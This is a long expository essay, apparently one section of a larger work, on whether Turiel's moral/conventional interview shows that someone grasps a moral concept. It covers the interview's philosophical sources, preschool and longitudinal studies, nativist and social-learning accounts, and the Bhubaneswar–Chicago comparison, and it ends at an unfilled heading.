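# The moral–conventional distinction as a test of grasping a moral concept

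## What the test asks, and why passing it might show that someone grasps a moral concept

The moral–conventional distinction separates acts that people judge wrong whatever the rules are, such as hitting someone, from acts that they judge wrong only because a rule or custom forbids them, such as calling a teacher by her first name. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began studying it experimentally in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he and his collaborators, including Melanie Killen, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, found that most children respond differently to the two kinds of act by age four, and often earlier. Their view that morality and convention are separate domains of thought from early childhood is called social domain theory.

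Turiel's interview, usually called the moral/conventional task, has since become a test of understanding. Psychologists have given it to imprisoned psychopaths, philosophers have used the results to argue about moral responsibility, and researchers have put similar questions to language models. In each case, the idea is that someone who passes grasps what it is for an act to be morally wrong, while someone who fails knows only which acts are forbidden. Drawing that conclusion from a few answers about playground behaviour requires further argument.

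### Two misdeeds and one interview

Take two of the stock cases. A child wants the swing that another child is using, and pushes him off it. A child comes to school in pajamas. The philosopher Stephen Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, breaks the procedure into four steps. The interviewer tells the short story, asks whether the act was OK, asks whether it would be OK in other places and at other times, and asks whether it would be OK if somebody in authority said so. The interviewer never uses the word "moral", so a four-year-old doesn't need to know it. Most versions also ask why the act is wrong. The typical answers look like this:

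| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pajamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Was that OK? | No | No |
| Would it be OK if your teacher said there was no rule against it? | No | Yes |
| Would it be OK at a school in another town, or another country? | No | Yes |
| Would it have been OK when your grandparents were children? | No | Yes |
| Why is it wrong? | He got hurt | You're not allowed to; nobody dresses like that at school |

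The child's answers about permission and about other places and times, called criterion judgments, determine how her judgment of an act is classified. Her judgment is authority-independent if she holds that the act stays wrong even when a teacher permits it, and generalizable if she holds that it is wrong elsewhere and at other times. A judgment of wrongness with both features fits the moral pattern. In the conventional pattern, she judges the act wrong only here and only while the authorities forbid it. The two criteria also allow two mixed combinations, which the scheme doesn't label. For example, a child could say that an act stays wrong when the teacher permits it but would be fine abroad. The scheme therefore works well only if people seldom give mixed answers.

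Researchers sort the replies to the "why" question into justification categories, separating appeals to harm, injustice or rights from appeals to custom, orders, social coordination or likely punishment. Sources differ on whether these reasons are part of the moral response pattern itself. Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, counts an appeal to harm, justice or rights as a third component of the pattern, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classification that rests on the criterion judgments alone. If these reasons are part of the pattern, then moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights by definition, and no experiment could find a moral judgment about a harmless act. If they are left out, experiments can test whether moral judgments always concern those things.

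Some researchers add questions to the list. The philosopher Victor Kumar, in *Moral judgment as a natural kind* (2015), counts "how seriously wrong is the action" among the standard questions and argues that seriousness is part of what people mean by morality. Richard Shweder, a cultural psychologist who compared judgments in India and Chicago, used eight questions. Stich points out that several of them have no counterpart in Turiel's interview: whether the act is a sin, whether it would be wrong if done in secret, how serious it is, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who does it.

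Social domain theorists also ask how serious a violation is and whether it should be punished, but they don't use the answers to classify it as moral or conventional. They argue that seriousness doesn't reliably separate the two. In studies that Turiel reported, participants judged a boy's wearing a dress to school to be more serious than the theft of an eraser, although wearing the dress breaks only a convention and the theft wrongs somebody. They reject punishment because, as Smetana and two colleagues wrote in 2018, "all rule violations are, by definition, unacceptable, wrong, and punishable", so a child's wish to see a culprit punished doesn't show which kind of rule he broke. Both objections seem right as far as they go. They also mean that two teams can both report that some group "moralizes" an act when they have measured different things, which is Stich's main complaint about the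 field.

### The child who knows only punishment

Turiel designed the interview to settle a disagreement with his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg, following the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, held that moral thinking develops in stages and starts out as obedience. Both called a young child's morality "heteronomous", meaning that it is a set of rules other people impose and enforce. On Kohlberg's account, children between about two and a half and six judge acts wrong because they know the acts are likely to be punished, and they have hardly any other notion of wrongness. Only later do they begin to see that some rules differ in kind from others. Turiel called this a "differentiation" model, since morality starts out mixed up with everything else that adults demand and separates from it with age. He thought the two were separate from the start.

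Kohlberg's account predicts how a young child will answer in the interview. She first says that pushing and wearing pajamas are both wrong. The interviewer then asks her to suppose that the teacher allows both. On this account, only the command and the punishment made either act wrong, and the teacher's permission removes them. She should therefore give the same answers in both columns of the table.

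The evidence lies in the contrast between children's answers about pushing and their answers about pajamas. The answer about pushing would prove little alone, because a child who insists that pushing would still be wrong might only be cautious. Perhaps she doesn't believe that any teacher would really allow it, or she expects her mother to punish her anyway. But she would then have as much reason to be cautious about pajamas, and children readily say that pajamas would be fine.

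The results strongly supported Turiel on this point. They show that young children sort misdeeds into at least two kinds. Calling one of these kinds "moral" requires a further argument, for which Turiel turned to philosophers.

### Borrowed criteria

From the early 1950s until around 1990, moral philosophers wrote a great deal about what distinguishes moral judgments from other judgments. R.M. Hare started much of this work with *The Language of Morals* (1952), where he proposed that moral rules must be universalizable, meaning that they contain only general terms and no proper names or definite descriptions. Stich notes that a rule for "people who have four left-handed grandparents" would meet this requirement, because it applies to everyone who fits the phrase, wherever and whenever they live.

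Turiel turned this into a prediction about children's answers. If a child's judgment about the swing is moral, she should extend it to other children, schools and times in similar circumstances. This differs considerably from Hare's test because Turiel does not count the existence of a rule among the "similar circumstances". The rule against pajamas can be stated as "Pupils whose school has a dress code should keep to it", which passes Hare's test easily because it contains no names. It fails Turiel's version only because the interviewer asks the child to imagine a school without the rule.

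The permission question has a different ancestor. In 1978 Alan Gewirth wrote that moral obligations are categorical: they set requirements that people "cannot rightly evade" by consulting their own desires, their changeable opinions and ideals, or "institutional practices". Turiel quoted the passage and took up its last item. If institutions cannot dissolve a moral obligation, then someone who thinks of an act as morally wrong should think it wrong even after the principal has lifted the rule. (The interview leaves the rest of Gewirth's list alone. Nobody asks the child whether the push would be OK if he had wanted the swing very badly.)

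Turiel relied mostly on his Berkeley colleague John Searle for his account of convention. In 1969 Searle had distinguished rules that regulate something people could do anyway, as table manners regulate eating, from constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. Without the rules of chess, for example, people could move the pieces but could not castle or give check. Similarly, if "proper school clothes" exist only because a community counts certain clothes as proper, the community can change which clothes count, and another community may already count different ones. Turiel accordingly described conventions as local and alterable, and held that they serve to coordinate social life.

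He also held that moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights, because a child can see the harm for herself. This idea came less from philosophers than from his own theory of how children learn. When one child hits another, he wrote in 1977, the perception of a transgression "stems from features intrinsic to the event", such as what happens to the victim.

The interview can show at most that a child's judgment is moral in kind, not that it is correct. William Frankena, who took part in the same debate, pointed out that "moral" has two opposites. Calling a judgment moral as opposed to *immoral* praises it, while calling it moral as opposed to *non-moral* only distinguishes it from other sorts of judgment, such as legal, aesthetic or prudential ones. The philosophers wanted an account of the second sense. Frankena accepted that the definition he favoured therefore did not rule out "Nazi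 ethics" as a morality. So a person may grasp the concept of moral wrongness perfectly well and apply it abominably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes writers in Turiel's tradition for sometimes showing that a judgment is moral in kind and then writing as though they had shown it to be true.

A worse difficulty is that the philosophers never agreed on what makes a rule or judgment moral. Besides universalizability, they proposed that moral rules entail commands to oneself, that they override all other considerations, and that breaking them brings social reproach or guilt. Alasdair MacIntyre and others denied that all moral judgments are universalizable, and followers of Wittgenstein denied that moral judgments must have any feature in common. Stephen Toulmin thought that a concern for the harmony of society was part of the meaning of "moral", but under Turiel's scoring, a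 participant who explains a wrong by saying that it disrupts social life has given a conventional reason.

Stich poses a dilemma about what Turiel means by "moral judgment." If the term has its ordinary meaning, Turiel has to show, rather than stipulate, that such judgments are authority-independent and generalizable, and he offered no analysis of ordinary usage. If it is a technical term, he may define it as he likes, but then finding that children make "moral judgments" in his sense doesn't show that they make moral judgments in the ordinary sense. I can't see a way out of this dilemma as long as the criteria rest on philosophical authority alone. Stich himself suggests treating moral judgment as a natural kind like gold, whose marks scientists discover by examining clear samples. That defence depends on whether the marks reliably occur together.

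The philosopher Shaun Nichols has used the interview against Allan Gibbard's theory that calling an act wrong means saying that guilt and resentment over it would be rational. Nichols argues that four-year-olds pass the test but children don't understand guilt until about seven, so moral judgments cannot be judgments about guilt. His argument works only if passing reflects what he calls "a basic capacity for moral judgment". In *Questioning origins*, Rebekka Hufendiek (2025) surveys recent work on the evolution of morality, finds that it still has no agreed concept of morality, and argues that choosing one always brings in ethical or metaethical assumptions. Turiel assumes that institutions cannot make or unmake a moral wrong.

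### The same verdict on different grounds

Suppose that two children, Ana and Ben, condemn exactly the same acts at school: pushing, stealing, chewing gum, and wearing pajamas. Ana condemns each act because the adults forbid it. Ben condemns the gum and the pajamas for that reason too, but he condemns pushing because it hurts somebody. As long as the school forbids every hurtful act, an interviewer who asks only "is it wrong?" will get the same answers from both children, however many acts she asks about. Their answers will differ if she asks them to imagine that there is no rule against pushing. Ana then has no reason to condemn it, but Ben does, because pushing would still hurt somebody.

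Ana and Ben agree about which acts are wrong but disagree about why. Here, grasping a moral concept means judging acts by what makes them wrong, including in new cases. Ana judges by the rule book instead, so she would go along with a cruel act if her next school permitted it.

Nicholas Southwood's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (*Mind*, 2011) gives the most exact account of the difference between moral and conventional judgments. Philosophers had usually looked for the difference in the principles behind people's judgments. What he calls the Form View holds that moral principles have a special logical form, such as being universal. The Content View holds that they have a special subject, such as respect for persons. Southwood rejects both and proposes a Grounds View, on which the difference lies in the role that social practices play in supporting the judgment.

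In a review for Jotwell, the legal philosopher W.A. Edmundson explains that someone may condemn an act that falls under a moral heading but have only law or custom in mind as the reason. For example, a clerk might think it wrong to open other people's letters purely because the office handbook says so. The content of his judgment is respect for persons, but he has not made a moral judgment. On the Grounds View, a judgment is moral only if the grounds that the person has in mind, or would offer if pushed, do not rest on a social practice, except derivatively. A conventional judgment must rest at least partly on a practice that the person believes is accepted in their own group.

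This explains both criterion questions. A teacher's permission changes the practice, and the practice doesn't apply in another country. A judgment that rests on the practice should therefore change in both cases, while any other judgment should stay the same. The answers are evidence of what the judgment rests on, which is what the interviewer wants to find out.

The symptoms can make a moral judgment look conventional or a conventional one look moral. Driving on the left in France is wrong because it kills people, and the French practice of driving on the right only determines which side is deadly. In Southwood's terms, the practice is derivative and the judgment is moral. But driving on the left would be fine if France switched sides, so an interviewer would record the judgment as conventional. Southwood also allows that people sometimes hold the whole world to their own group's customs,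 which he calls a "highly objectionable parochialism" (quoted in David Borman's *Validity, Standing, Community*, 2024). Such people will say that breaking those customs is wrong abroad too, although their only ground for saying so is the customs themselves. Pushing and pajamas are good test cases largely because they raise neither problem.

Kumar objects that many people can use moral concepts before they have any theory of what grounds them, so grounds cannot be part of the ordinary concept. He adds that someone who traces morality to God's will, or to the nature of rational agency, still has a view about morality. This is a reason not to include harm in the definition. His objection is weaker against Southwood, who on Edmundson's reading requires only the reason a person has in mind or would give if pressed. A child who says "because he'd cry" has given such a reason without having any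 theory. The permission question also reveals the ground when the child can't put it into words, because she only has to say whether the act is still wrong if it is permitted.

Borman's own objection is harder to dismiss. He adapts John Harris's survival lottery, imagining a society whose members accept a duty to give up their lives when doing so would save more people. They would morally condemn a member who shirked, but Borman thinks their shared practice supports that condemnation in its own right, and that they could aptly say "that's not how we do things". If he is right, some moral judgments rest partly on a practice, and it is unclear how a member should answer when an interviewer asks whether shirking would be OK if the lottery were abolished.

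Even where the criterion judgments do track the ground, they show less than the label "moral pattern" suggests. Southwood, as Edmundson notes, deliberately does not say what is *sufficient* to make a judgment moral. Neil Levy, in *Imaginative resistance and the moral/conventional distinction*, argues that any concept that applies because of more basic facts is authority-independent. A teacher can't make a heavy box light by announcing that it is, or make it sensible to touch a hot stove. A child may well say that touching the stove would be a bad idea even if the teacher allowed it, in another country, and in her grandparents' day. That judgment is prudential, and it differs from the judgment about the swing in the reason the child gives. She says "you would burn yourself" about the stove and "he got hurt" about the swing. Telling the two judgments apart therefore requires the reasons that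 the official scoring leaves out.

A third child, Cleo, has memorized two lists, one headed "wrong if there's a rule" and the other "wrong no matter what", and pushing is on the second. She will give the same answers as Ben to every question about permission and place without thinking of the child who falls. To detect this, the interviewer would have to ask about a push that hurts no one, for instance by describing two children who have agreed to shove each other into a pile of leaves, and see whether Cleo still calls it wrong.

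## Preschool children and the teacher who allows hitting

Young children may sort misdeeds they see differently from misdeeds in stories about swings and pajamas. Nucci and Turiel studied whether they do in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (1976). Pairs of researchers visited ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California, for two ninety-minute sessions each. When a child broke a rule or hurt somebody, one researcher taped a running description of the event and marked people's reactions on a checklist. The other questioned a child aged three to five who had seen it. The researchers counted the child as seeing the act as moral if she thought it wrong even without a rule, and as conventional if she thought it wrong only while a rule was in effect.

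Later a trained judge who didn't know the hypothesis read the descriptions and sorted the events by a different standard. The judge classed an event as moral if it resulted in an injustice, such as an injury, a loss or a broken promise, and as conventional if it disrupted the social order, for example through a mess, bad manners or jumping rope indoors.

The children answered a question about rules, while the judge looked for victims. The published version, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1978), reported that the two classifications agreed in 83% of cases. Guessing would have produced agreement in about half, if moral and conventional events were as evenly balanced throughout as they were at the first four schools (48 moral, 50 conventional). Agreement was higher in the first batch of interviews, at 43 of 46 events.

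### Who reacts, and how

The checklists recorded how people reacted to each kind of misdeed, which a child can learn from. At the first four schools, children reacted to 82.5% of the moral events and adults to 37.5%. The children who reacted were almost always the victims. In two thirds of cases they cried or shouted angry commands, and in a third they hit back or did something similar. In all but four of the fifty conventional breaches, only an adult reacted. In three of those four, the child who reacted was copying what an adult had just done.

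In the full study, children and adults reacted equally often to moral events, contrary to the early impression that children mostly settle these matters among themselves. As first thought, adults started almost all the reactions to conventional breaches.

Adults also talked differently about moral and conventional events. Faced with a mess or a noise, the teachers mostly gave orders or asked for proper behaviour, and in about a quarter of the events they stated the rule. After a child had hurt another or taken something from them, 85% of the adults' responses explained the injury to the offender or dealt with the victim's feelings. That percentage is rough because it rests on eighteen events at most. But the teachers were about equally angry in both cases. Nucci and Turiel rated the average intensity of adult reactions at 1.42 for moral events and 1.45 for conventional ones, and they quote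 a teacher who threatened to make a boy scrub off his crayon marks with scouring powder after school. Noticing what made adults angriest would therefore have given a child little help in learning the distinction.

Young children do care about conventions. In two studies with 224 children, Hardecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) had three- and five-year-olds watch somebody break the rules of a game or treat someone unfairly, and the children protested against both. It may also matter whose rule it is. Nobes and Pawson, in *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, told stories to 129 children aged four to nine and varied whether an adult or a child had invented, broken or changed the rule. The children thought conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by children. So preschoolers who ignore a mess on the classroom floor may think it is up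 to the teacher to enforce the teacher's rules.

### Which answers come first

Children become able to answer the interview's questions at different ages. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011) summarizes a 1990 study by Smetana and Braeges, which found that children of two and a half separated moral from conventional misdeeds only by whether they would be wrong elsewhere. By about three and a half, they also separated them by seriousness and by whether the wrongness depended on a rule. The same summary draws on Smetana's 1981 study and on Nucci and Turiel to report that by four, children distinguish the two fairly firmly for familiar events at home or in preschool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites both of those studies, and a 1982 study by Nucci and Nucci, as evidence for the moral pattern in participants from toddlers to adults.

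Comparing children of different ages cannot show how a given child changes, so Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012) followed the same children over time in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*. They interviewed 70 American children, all of them again after six months and 65 a third time after a year. The children came from middle-class families in a north-eastern suburb and were between two and a half and a little over four at the start. Each looked at drawings of a child hitting, shoving, teasing or calling names, and answered a fixed list of questions. The table gives the share of answers that fitted the moral pattern.

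| Question about hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling | Average age 3 years 5 months | 3 years 10 months | 4 years 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it OK? (No) | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Would it be OK if the teacher didn't see? (No) | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| Would it be OK if no one had ever told the child it was wrong? (No) | 87% | 86% | 90% |
| Would it be OK at home or at another school? (No) | 81% | 86% | 87% |
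| Would it be OK if all the teachers got together and said kids could do it? (No) | 69% | 65% | 63% |

The researchers use "authority independence" for the question about the teacher who doesn't see, which is really about getting caught. The last question describes authorities permitting the act, but the researchers score it as whether a moral rule can be altered. Children do worst on this question. At the end of the year, more than a third of their answers allowed the teachers to make hitting or teasing OK, and the children had not moved towards the moral pattern at all. Scores varied widely between children (a standard deviation of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1), which suggests that many children gave the same answer for all four acts.

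The researchers also gave the children five tasks on theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own desires and beliefs, and that those beliefs may be false. Children who scored higher at one interview were more likely to say, six months later, that teachers could permit hitting. This was true over both intervals, with age held constant. Smetana and colleagues read it as growing flexibility, but it could also reflect a change in how children interpret the question. A child who can imagine what the teachers believe may take "would it be OK then?" to mean "would they mind?".

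Despite these figures, the comparison Turiel needed, between children's answers about moral acts and their answers about conventional ones, still holds. *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments* (Smetana, Rote and colleagues, 2012), a second paper on a year-long study of 70 children of the same ages, made that comparison. Already at the first interview, the children distinguished the two kinds of act on every criterion except deserved punishment, where only the older children did. Kohlberg's child, who thinks an act is wrong only because it is forbidden or punished, should have given the same answers for both. The figures do undermine using the permission question to pass or fail a single person, because ordinary four-year-olds, asked about moral acts such as hitting and teasing, give the "wrong" answer more than a third of the time.

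Some of the variation between children has little to do with morality. The same paper links surgency (roughly, being outgoing and active) and effortful control (the ability to hold back an impulse) to a better understanding that moral wrongs are wrong everywhere. But children with more effortful control were slower to develop the view that moral rules can't be altered. Girls developed that view faster than boys.

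In a 2002 conference paper discussed by the philosopher David Shoemaker, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker used moral and conventional misdeeds that children rated as equally serious. According to the quotation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the children then didn't distinguish the two kinds, either in judging whether they depended on a rule or in the reasons they gave, and they tended to find the conventional behaviour more obligatory. If that is right, preschoolers may separate the usual items partly because hitting is more serious than chewing gum. A single conference paper is weak evidence against decades of interviews, and Turiel had an example in which the conventional misdeed seemed worse, since participants judged the boy in a dress more harshly than the eraser thief. But in most of the standard items, the moral misdeed is also the more serious one.

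To identify a child like Cleo, who has only memorized her lists, an interviewer has to describe a hit that hurts nobody. Zelazo, Helwig and Lau came close to this in 1996 with a story in which hitting gave someone pleasure. According to Smetana and colleagues' summary, three-year-olds could predict what people would do when hitting caused pain, as it normally does, but not when it gave pleasure. Three-year-olds may be unable to keep in mind the supposition that the test requires. For most of the period in which the moral pattern emerges, then, it is hard to tell a child who judges by harm from one who has memorized a good list.

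A child's reasons are weaker evidence that she grasps the moral concept than one would hope. *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* describes preschoolers who had to explain to another child why somebody should be punished. They cited the rule when a toy had been sorted into the wrong box, but for a theft they mostly just said "He stole", without mentioning a rule or a victim. The researchers suppose that the children took the moral norm for granted between them. That is plausible, but a child who had only memorized a list of forbidden acts would also say "He stole".

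### If God commanded it

A teacher is a weak authority for this purpose, since a child can expect her parents to overrule him. In 1993 Nucci and Turiel asked Christian and Jewish children whether stealing would be right if God, whom nobody can overrule, commanded it. Most said it would still be wrong.

When a child who believes in God says stealing would be wrong even if God allowed it, her answer is much harder to explain as caution. If stealing were wrong only because it was forbidden, God would be the one to lift the ban, and she would have nobody left to fear. A common reply is to reject the supposition and say that God would never command such a thing. Unless the child is just reporting a known divine preference, she must have some idea of what is bad about stealing that makes a good God unlikely to want it, and this idea can't be that God forbids it. Plato's *Euthyphro* centers on the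 same point.

A "yes" would have been difficult to score. A devout person may believe that God's will determines what is morally right, as some theologians have argued, and it would be odd to say that she therefore lacks the concept of moral wrongness. The question is informative only when the answer is "no", which shows that the judgment doesn't rest on command.

The same study produced an awkward result about religious rules. Orthodox Jewish children judged a variety of religious offences that seem to have nothing to do with morality to be authority-independent but not generalizable. A child could think this way about a dietary law, for example, because it doesn't come from teachers or rabbis and they can't cancel it, yet it binds only Jews. The scheme has no name for this mixed combination. The permission question doesn't show what the judgment rests on here, because the people in the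 story have no power over the command. To find out, the interviewer would have to ask what the child would think if the command itself were removed.

Kumar replies that the marks of moral judgment should usually occur together, though there may be exceptions. That is a fair reply to one study, but this exception has a recognizable cause and would presumably recur wherever children learn rules they think no human can change.

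### From a cry to a prohibition

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the position of Turiel and others, called constructivism, as the view that children work out moral ideas from their dealings with other people, rather than being born with them or copying them from their parents. On this view, that is also how a four-year-old comes to think that the teacher's permission doesn't make hitting acceptable. Turiel's fullest account, from 1983, concerns a case he called Event A, which adds a blow to the push off the swing.

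On Turiel's account, a child who sees one child hit another can work out for herself that it is wrong. She notices that the victim is in pain and why the other child did it. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt and disliked, and considers whether the motive was good enough. She then compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, when a boy would have been on a swing and nobody would have been crying. She prefers that outcome and infers that people ought not to hit each other. In Turiel's words, a child can "generate prescriptions through abstractions from the experience itself".

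The first part of this is plausible. Victims in the Santa Cruz preschools showed their feelings immediately and loudly, and a child who is herself the victim has even less to infer. Some evidence also suggests that feeling for victims is related to moral judgments in particular. In *Following My Head and My Heart*, Ball, Smetana and Sturge-Apple (2016) tested 108 preschoolers of about three and a half and found that the more empathic children judged moral misdeeds, but not conventional ones, to be more severe. The children's criterion judgments were instead associated with understanding false beliefs.

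The step about motives is less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how the child knows which motives are valid. Wanting a swing doesn't justify a push, but wanting to get a smaller child out of the path of the swing might. To tell these apart, she already needs an idea of what justifies hurting someone, which is much of what the account was meant to explain. Preschoolers are also not very good at judging motives. In a 2011 study, Killen and colleagues told children about somebody who accidentally threw away an object that another child wanted. Children who failed standard false-belief tasks misread the intention and judged the accident more harshly. Yet children of that age do give the moral pattern for hitting, so a crude version of this step is apparently enough.

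Turiel also has to explain why the child prefers the outcome without tears. The memory of her own pain explains why she wouldn't want to be hit, but not why she should mind when somebody else is. A child who dislikes the boy on the swing might make the same comparison and enjoy the result. Turiel therefore needs a child who already cares to some extent about other people's suffering. He seldom mentions emotion, and Nichols's rival account, which adds feeling to learned rules, starts from this gap.

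The last step is the most difficult, because "It would have been better if he hadn't been hurt" doesn't entail "people ought not to hit". If a girl trips over her own feet, it would also have been better if she hadn't, but nobody infers that she did wrong. The comparison doesn't single out moral misdeeds either. A clean floor is better than one covered in paint, so the same reasoning should produce an equally firm prohibition on making a mess. The inference needs a further premise, perhaps that people shouldn't cause others pain without a good reason. If adults supply that premise, the child has learned her morality from them, and if she is born with it, the nativists are right. The constructivist has to say that she builds it too, and explain what she builds it from.

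Turiel's own observations suggest one answer, though he doesn't give it in this passage. The child may hear the "ought" from the victim. Preschool victims cry, but they also issue angry commands. "Stop it!" is already a prescription, and it comes from the person it protects. A child who has often heard it and shouted it herself has an idea of a demand that teachers didn't make and can't withdraw. This can't be the whole explanation, since children also protest when somebody plays a game wrongly, but it would make the inference from suffering to prohibition much shorter.

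The account handles the permission question well. If the child reached her verdict because of the victim's pain, she judges on the same ground as Ben, and the way she formed the judgment explains why permission doesn't change it. That would supply the step from her verdict to the moral pattern of answers, which the Stanford article treats as unexplained.

### Born with it, or taught

The philosopher Susan Dwyer thinks the premise is more or less inborn. In "Moral Competence" (1999), she compared moral development with Chomsky's account of language. Chomsky had argued that children master the grammar of their language so early and uniformly, on so little evidence, that they must be born with a universal grammar. Dwyer noted that the distinction between morality and convention also appears very early and, she held, everywhere. She concluded that children come with "something akin to a Universal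 Moral Grammar". Richard Joyce, John Mikhail and, in a 2005 paper, Nichols have used the same findings to argue that morality has a substantial innate component. Jesse Prinz, and Edouard Machery with Ron Mallon, have written detailed replies.

Nativism predicts that the distinction will appear on roughly the same schedule however the adults around a child behave, even in children whose social experience is unusual. Some evidence supports this. Children with a variety of developmental disorders, including autism, show the usual pattern. Infants who can't yet speak look longer at individuals who help than at those who hinder. Some psychologists take this to be the beginning of morality, though Smetana and colleagues regard looking times as only indirect evidence of what toddlers understand.

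But the analogy with language is weakest on its central point, because Chomsky's argument depends on the child having little evidence to learn from, and a child in a Santa Cruz preschool has plenty. Adults explain moral misdeeds to her by pointing to the injured party and conventional ones by giving orders or citing rules, and she sees the victims cry. She could learn the distinction from this without knowing any of it in advance. The universality of the distinction is also weak evidence that it is innate, since hitting hurts in every country, and children who infer from the pain that it is wrong will reach the same conclusion everywhere.

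On the social learning account, children learn from parents and teachers both the rules and how to treat them. They should then regard a rule as unchangeable if the adults around them do, whether or not breaking it hurts anyone. The Orthodox children fit this prediction well. They couldn't have learned from a victim's cries that human authority can't change a religious rule, so someone must have taught them. Social learning explains less well why children elsewhere don't come to see the rule against crayon marks as unchangeable too, given how fiercely teachers react to the marks. They would have to attend to what adults say rather than how angry they are, and for that they need some grasp of the difference between "you hurt him" and "that's the rule".

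One of the four schools, a Montessori preschool, would have made a good test because its teachers corrected conventional misdeeds but didn't respond to moral ones. If children there still distinguished the two as well as the others did, they can't have learned to do so from their teachers' explanations, though they might have learned from their parents'. The 1976 paper gives only a single figure for all the interviews together, so readers can't compare the schools, but a new study could.

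### What the newer studies change

Recent research has studied children too young for the interview to work well, and its results give less support to the idea that morality and convention are separate from the start. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances*, a study from the University of Munich, followed 93 children from age two and a half to three and a half. The children watched puppets hurt somebody, destroy property or sort objects incorrectly. The researchers asked them whether each act was acceptable and recorded whether they protested unprompted. At two and a half, judgments of moral and conventional misdeeds correlated at 0.78, so a child who strongly condemned one kind usually condemned the other. A year later the correlation had fallen to 0.30.

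The differentiation model that Turiel attacked predicts a falling correlation, but on a very different timetable. In Kohlberg's sequence, morality separates from convention only in the late stages, long after the preschool years, whereas these children were beginning to separate the two before age four. Children can also judge hitting more severely than mis-sorting while the two judgments still rise and fall together from child to child, for example because some toddlers say "not OK" to everything. A high correlation therefore doesn't contradict Smetana and colleagues, who compared average answers and found a difference on almost every criterion.

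The parts of a moral response seem to become more closely related over the same year. Paulus, Eilts and Essler studied 94 children of the same ages, measuring how aroused a child became at seeing harm or destruction, whether she protested, how she evaluated the act and whether she wanted it punished. In toddlers these measures were largely unrelated. By three and a half they were more closely related, and the children responded more consistently across scenarios. So a child of two and a half may answer "no, it's not OK" without having the other responses.

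*Emotion regulation and moral and social rule awareness in early childhood* (2026) found that preschoolers with better strategies for managing their emotions scored higher on understanding moral rules (a correlation of 0.69), but also on understanding social rules (0.74). The study's design can't show causes, and any contribution the skill makes isn't specific to morality. General maturity alone could produce both correlations.

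Young children are also confident that morality isn't a matter of opinion, but they become less so as they get older. Khan (2025), in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, cites experiments in which children aged four to six conceded that grapes were yummy only "for some people" but made no such concession about whether helping was good, and a finding that preschoolers are more objectivist about morality than nine-year-olds or adults. Together with the theory-of-mind results, this makes it doubtful that showing the moral pattern more strongly always means understanding more, since older children and those who are better at reading minds sometimes show it less.

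The Munich result hardest to square with Turiel is that children's conventional judgments at two and a half predicted their moral judgments a year later (a standardized coefficient of 0.48). If morality grew from the perception of pain and convention from the commands of adults, there would be no obvious reason for a toddler who objects to a wrongly sorted toy to object firmly to hitting at three. Such a toddler may just be more advanced in general. But the result would also be expected if children first learned that there are things one mustn't do, and only later, by seeing victims cry and hearing adults explain, that some of them are wrong for reasons that don't depend on what a teacher allows.

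## A widow who eats fish and a family that eats its dog: moral condemnation without an obvious victim

Almost every moral misdeed in the preschool interviews had a victim, who was usually crying. Turiel's theory also predicts that if people anywhere think an act harms nobody, wrongs nobody and violates nobody's rights, they will treat it as a breach of convention or a personal matter. Since the 1980s researchers have looked for exceptions in India, Brazil, Mongolia and China, and have found many people who condemn apparently victimless acts whatever the local custom. The argument since then has mostly been about whether these people see a victim that the researchers missed.

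### Chicken after a funeral

In a 1987 paper, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller compared moral judgments in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in eastern India, and Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. They interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen. According to the summary of Shweder's *Culture and moral development* (online edition, 2012), the Indians came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families and the Americans from Jewish and Christian families.

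The researchers used 39 short stories about practices ranging from forms of address to begging, wife beating and funeral rites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces three of them. In one, a man walks up to a dog sleeping on the road and kicks it. In another, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. In the third, a widow eats fish two or three times a week.

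Both groups condemned the kick, and their answers counted as moral judgments. The Americans saw nothing wrong with the chicken or the fish. The Hindu participants thought the son and the widow had done something quite serious, and their answers to the follow-up questions counted as moral judgments too. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a social convention, because they saw the whole social order as a moral order.

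Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year. They pointed out that the two groups held very different beliefs about the consequences of what the son and the widow did. In Bhubaneswar people believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation, as Shweder himself had reported two years earlier. They also believed that fish was a "hot" food that would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, and that she might then have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Someone who believes this and condemns the widow is condemning an injury to her husband. A Chicagoan who believed it might well condemn her too. According to this reply, the two groups agree that harming people is wrong but disagree about which acts harm people.

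They also found it suspicious that Shweder's American participants made so few conventional judgments, when Americans in Turiel's own studies made many. If the questions made conventional answers rare even in Chicago, we can conclude less from their near-absence in India. The complaint seems fair, because Shweder's eight questions differed so much from Turiel's.

The reply about beliefs is strong against these two examples, but it shows only that people who hold the rule also believe that breaking it does harm. They may not condemn the act because of that belief. A community that has long forbidden widows to eat fish could easily acquire a story about what happens if they do. An interviewer could test this by asking participants whether eating fish would still be wrong if the husband's spirit didn't mind, much as Nucci and Turiel asked children to suppose that God commanded stealing. The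 reply also makes the theory harder to refute. Few taboos lack a belief that breaking them brings misfortune, and if offended spirits count as victims, it will be hard to find a condemned act without a victim.

### Asking who was hurt

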